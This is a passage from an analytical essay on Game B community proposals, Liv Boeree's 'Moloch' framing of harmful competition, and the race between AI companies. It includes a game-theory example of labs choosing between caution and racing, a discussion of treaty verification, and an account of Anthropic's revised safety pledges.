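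The claim about better collaboration is weaker for larger groups. Rutt thought "coherence" was central to Game B, meaning that people work together unusually well because they share knowledge and values and trust one another. He told Denizen that he could often reach it with one other person, found it harder with three or four, and had no hope of it in a 25-person video meeting. Four people have six relationships to maintain, 25 have 300, and 150 have 11,175. Schmachtenberger's own warning that groups become less effective per member as they grow applies here.

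Rutt's solution was to keep communities near the Dunbar number of about 150 people, or at most ten times larger, and connect them through shared rules for trade, migration and communication. Hall favours small units because people who meet repeatedly can punish cheating, while strangers can't. But a civilisation of 300 million people would need two million communities of 150, and no community could keep track of all the others. The problem of dealing with strangers would return between communities. Game A handles this problem with courts, credit ratings and police, and Game B would need its own versions or something better.

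The proposed timetable also raises the question of defence. Early on, Game B communities would depend on the society around them. P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on the Emergence of the Game B of Universal Cooperation* lists "parasitizing Game A to boot up Game B" among the topics of a 2019 conversation between the founders. That's a sensible way to start, but *A Journey to GameB* then has a few million people leaving the authority of every Game A state by about 2045. After that, they would need a way to defend themselves against a hostile army. If they built a strong army, they would bring back much of the secrecy, hierarchy and rivalry they had left.

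### Experiment without a blueprint

Critics can fairly say that Game B lists the properties of a good society without a mechanism for producing them. *Exploring Cooperation the Path to Utopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a much better world may be possible but not achievable, a distinction such lists tend to blur. Even friends of the project lost patience. The reader who had seen Rutt's last essays also remembered a roast where the guests insisted that Game B "has to be more than a meme" and asked what it was.

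Rutt replied that nobody can design a civilisation in advance, because its members respond to the design in ways no planner can predict. He proposed "ProtoBs", small communities that would each try a different formula. One might share all its income, another some of it and a third none. People could move easily between them and take what they had learned with them. Over time the successful arrangements would spread and the rest would disappear.

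This is a respectable mechanism, but it works by selection, so Alexander's problem applies to it too. Communities that compete for members and money will come to resemble whichever ones recruit best, and those needn't be the best places to live. Hall sees this danger and says that many intentional communities fail because they try to match the brochure, and that people who display virtue now get further than people who have it. The organisers of such an experiment need to choose a measure of success that is hard to fake before they see the results. They could count how many members stay for ten years, or how many children choose to remain as adults. They could also test the results against Rutt's claim that Americans must take about 80% less from the earth.

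Schmachtenberger's version is easier to check because he states requirements. He says a viable civilisation must reuse its materials, remove rivalry from the spaces where people develop dangerous technology, and make decisions at least as well when more people take part. Looking for institutions that already meet some of these requirements may be more useful than inventing a civilisation from nothing. Modern societies are very good at helping strangers finish a task together, through contracts, courts and job listings. They do much less to help people find others to play music or raise children with, and a ProtoB could start there.

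So far there is little to measure. *A Journey to GameB* predicted the first ProtoBs in 2021 or 2022, but by 2026 Life Itself mentioned them only as something Rutt liked to talk about. The closest thing to a result is the original group, which Rutt says never had more than about a hundred people. The theory predicts that cooperation is easiest in groups of that size, below the Dunbar number. The members lived far apart and did much of their work online, so the group wasn't a fair test of village life. Still, they were well-meaning and agreed on the goal, and without any rules for settling disputes they couldn't stay together.

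## Boeree's Moloch and the race between AI companies

Boeree would keep most rivalry, whereas Rutt and Schmachtenberger hoped to replace it with something better. She thinks capitalism has produced more prosperity than any other economic system. Her examples of good competition include the Olympics and the search for the Higgs boson, in which rival teams of physicists checked each other's results. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, she said that competition is healthy when the rewards to each competitor match what is good for the whole. She uses the name Moloch for competition in which the two don't match.

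Boeree's most personal example is the beauty filter, software that reshapes a face in a photograph. When she applied one to a picture she had liked, she stopped liking the original. Prettier pictures attract more followers, so even influencers who would rather not use filters use them, and once everyone does, nobody stands out. Boeree then publicly refused to use them and gained followers. She concludes that some traps are harder to escape than others, and that the Cold War powers had much less choice about building missiles than she had about using filters.

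Boeree says four conditions contribute to Moloch: poor information, weak penalties, no effective overseer and many players. Doping in sport shows how they combine. If a runner has 30 rivals and each has a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of them cheats is about 79%. Even a runner who mostly trusts each rival can therefore expect an unfair race, and may decide to cheat too. Greenberg suggested that competitors also need some way to bind themselves in advance, and Boeree agreed.

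### The talk and the podcast

Boeree applied this to AI in *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, an October 2023 TED talk. She begins with competition that works, such as carmakers trying to build the safest car. She then turns to beauty filters and to news editors, who copy each other's alarming headlines and lose the public's trust. She says pollution and deforestation come from the same kind of badly designed incentives.

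Boeree argues that AI companies are in this trap too. They compete for computing power, money and talent, and the pressure to go fast squeezes out safety testing. A chief executive who trusts their own team to build AI safely still has a reason to hurry, because a less careful team might release its system first. Investors also want quick returns. Boeree says people have escaped such traps before, and that regulation may help, but she thinks the companies' leaders have the most influence. She wants them to give up some individual success for the common good and to compete on security and alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

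The argument depends on safety being difficult. In January 2024, Boeree told the cardiologist Eric Topol on his podcast, Ground Truths, that more competition would be welcome if powerful AI were "trivially easy" to align. She also worries about the attitude of some leaders. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The remark reminded her of herself as a young poker player. She thinks that attitude is fine in poker, where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders lose little, but not when people are building something that could harm everybody.

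Boeree started her Win-Win podcast in March 2023 with *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*. They connect her Moloch to his metacrisis and discuss how escaping one trap can make others worse. For example, the international order built after 1945 helped to prevent nuclear war, but it also left countries dependent on fragile global systems and put more strain on the planet. They end by calling for international cooperation and precaution. Schmachtenberger explained on The Great Simplification in 2024 that precaution means requiring the makers of a technology that might do irreversible harm to prove it safe before anyone else has to prove it dangerous.

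Boeree's recent guests disagree widely about AI. In September 2025 *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* featured Emmett Shear, a former interim head of OpenAI, who thinks trying to control AI with fixed values will fail and would rather teach it to care about people. In January 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that slow human institutions matter more than raw machine ability. In April Boeree brought together Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to discuss whether governments or markets should control AI. They used an "anti-debate" format, which ends with a search for common ground.

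Boeree's February 2026 episode, her first paid partnership, was about a Google DeepMind project that tests AI models on poker and other games. She told listeners that she had a direct financial incentive, which is good practice, but a company in the AI race has now paid one of the race's critics.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described how people who fear AI come to build it. They believe that scaling up existing methods will produce AGI, that nobody can stop every company and country from trying, and that whoever builds it first may control everything. If AGI escapes control, they will be no safer for having held back, and if somebody can control it, they would rather it were them. Racing looks like the best choice either way. It also looks blameless to them, because they think nobody can have a duty to stop something inevitable.

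He said there is a joke in AI safety circles that the fastest way to increase the risk is to found an organisation to reduce it. OpenAI's founders wanted to protect the world from DeepMind. Some of their staff, alarmed by OpenAI's own pace, left to found Anthropic. They decided they needed powerful models for safety research, which took a lot of money, and they accepted $300 million from Google. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later left too and started a company to build superintelligence.

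Schmachtenberger calls this the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he has ever seen, because the people who accept the argument stand to become rich and powerful. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. The claim that holding back makes nobody safer is weak because it treats the chance of disaster as fixed. A new competitor makes the others hurry, so joining the race can make disaster more likely. The premise of inevitability is also doubtful. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people have held back many tempting technologies, including human cloning.

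### A worked example

How much a lab should fear a disaster affects what kind of game it is playing. In an example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster, so each expects 5. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time, but there is a 10% chance of disaster. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 15%. A disaster lowers each lab's payoff by *D*, whoever caused it, so a lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 10, minus the chance of disaster times *D*.

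| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 50 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful: each gets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One races: the racer gets | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| One races: the careful lab gets | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Both race: each gets | 3.5 | −2.5 | −10 |

When *D* is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both labs race. Promises won't help much, because each lab gains by breaking its promise. Somebody has to punish racing or reward caution. A law that made labs pay for more of the damage they cause would do this by raising *D*, although a company can't pay out more than it has.

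When *D* is 50, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Each lab prefers caution if the other is cautious, and racing if the other races. Both would most like to be cautious together, but they lack trust. With these numbers, a lab should be cautious if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to be cautious. Inspections could provide that confidence without any fines.

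When *D* is 100, a lab does better to be cautious even if the other races. It would race only if it misjudged the danger or its own effect on that danger, so the remedy is better evidence. The game changes from one type to the next at *D* = 40 and *D* = 80. In all three games, two labs might rush towards a disaster that neither wants, so all three can look like Moloch from outside, but they need different remedies.

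The argument from inevitability can also lead a lab to race when it shouldn't. In the example, a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%. If it persuades itself that it adds only one percentage point, joining seems to add 4 to its expected winnings and only 1 to its expected loss from disaster, even when *D* is 100.

More competitors make this belief more tempting, because each one's contribution to the danger looks smaller. *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that danger can increase when there are more teams, and also when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The second finding complicates Boeree's claim that Moloch thrives on poor information. It helps a lab to know that its rivals are following safety rules, but if it learns that they are only a month behind, it may cut more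 corners.

### Would a treaty hold?

Schmachtenberger expects states to secretly break any ban on AI weapons, but Boeree is more hopeful because of past treaties. She told Clearer Thinking that treaties had helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to about 13,000 in thirty years, and that countries had kept Antarctica for peaceful science since 1959. She also cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

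The ozone treaty is a good test of both views because somebody cheated. Around 2013, emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to rise when they should have been falling. Scientists noticed the change at monitoring stations far from any factory and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. Schmachtenberger would expect this kind of secret defection, but the treaty survived because the gas stays in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

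Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The 1972 convention that banned them had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it.

AI falls somewhere between these cases. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but an improved algorithm is easy to hide because it fits on a memory stick. Boeree is excited about zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques to confirm that a warhead is genuine without exposing its design. Similar techniques might let a lab prove that it had run the required safety tests without revealing its model. That would help most in the stag hunt, since catching a cheat in a prisoner's dilemma achieves little unless a penalty follows.

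### Competing on safety

When Boeree posted her TED talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who works on AI alignment and game theory praised nearly all of it but doubted her appeal to leaders, because those who refused to race might get fired. The reader suggested that what matters is how much leaders would lose by showing restraint, so people should try to reduce that loss.

A month after the talk, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he hadn't been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors lost their seats. The board's formal authority counted for little once the staff opposed it. The dispute wasn't simply about safety, but any board that tried to slow its company down would face the same threat of staff leaving.

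Some leaders have more freedom than this suggests. The notes to Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* quote the independent writer Gwern, who argues that natural selection among companies is weak because they can't copy themselves reliably. Badly run companies survive beside good ones for decades. So a rich AI company could probably afford some extra safety testing, even if it couldn't afford to stop for a year.

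Anthropic provides the best test so far. The talk praised its Responsible Scaling Policy, published a month earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive had also said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

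This closely resembles the dilemma Boeree described in 2023. It also shows why Greenberg's point about binding commitments matters. Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it, so the pledge held only as long as the company wanted to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

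The stated reason fits a stag hunt, in which a company would be careful if the others were. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But a company that only wanted to win could give the same reason. A better test of its motives would be whether it supports binding rules that would slow every company, including itself.

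On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". He and the safety researchers who signed presumably want very different things from Anthropic, so the statement is stronger evidence of distrust than of agreement about what the company should do.

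Competition on safety still achieved something. GovAI says that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can make a voluntary promise while giving up little, and lawmakers can then require the same of its rivals. Anthropic's promise to stop didn't last, and it was the part of the policy that would have made the company lose the most. This supports the forum reader's view that how much a company would lose by holding back matters more than whether its leaders are willing to do it.

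### Does the name explain anything?

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Moloch is "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems. She doesn't count sadism, such as a serial killer's, as Moloch, because Moloch requires only that people follow the incentives of a bad game. But she also extends the word to a mindset, the selfishness of the few who start a race that others then have to join.

The two uses of "Moloch" lead to different predictions. Better leaders might solve the problem if the mindset is to blame, but if the incentives are, decent people will race too and replacing them will change little. The charge of vagueness is fair here, because someone who calls both of them Moloch can explain a reckless leader and a reluctant one equally well, so almost nothing that happens in the race could count against the idea.

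Each use can be tested separately. If rivalry causes the haste, a company with a secure lead should be more cautious, then speed up when a rival appears. Google roughly fits this pattern. It had built a chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but hadn't opened it to the general public. About two months after ChatGPT came out, Google announced a rival product. It may have held LaMDA back to protect its reputation or its search business as much as for safety, but the timing suggests competition changed its behaviour.

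Boeree ends her talk by saying that the real enemy is Moloch, not any chief executive or company. That could excuse people who deserve some blame. A fish farmer who switches off his filter may be protecting his only livelihood, but nobody has to found an AI company. Once someone has founded one, whether competition excuses racing depends on the payoffs. In the worked example, a lab that races when *D* is 10 is at least responding to a real incentive, while one that races when *D* is 100 has made a mistake. Boeree partly allows for this when she says that traps differ in strength.

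She also uses the name because she thinks "coordination problem" is too abstract to make anyone care, while an enemy with a name and a face gives people something to unite against. Strangers email her ideas for defeating Moloch, though she admits that many wouldn't work. The name has spread, and in September 2026 Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch* discussed a short film that uses it to portray the AI race. That is evidence that the name attracts attention, but attention could as easily make people fatalistic as make them act. Boeree says her own mood swings between the two, depending partly on how well she has slept.
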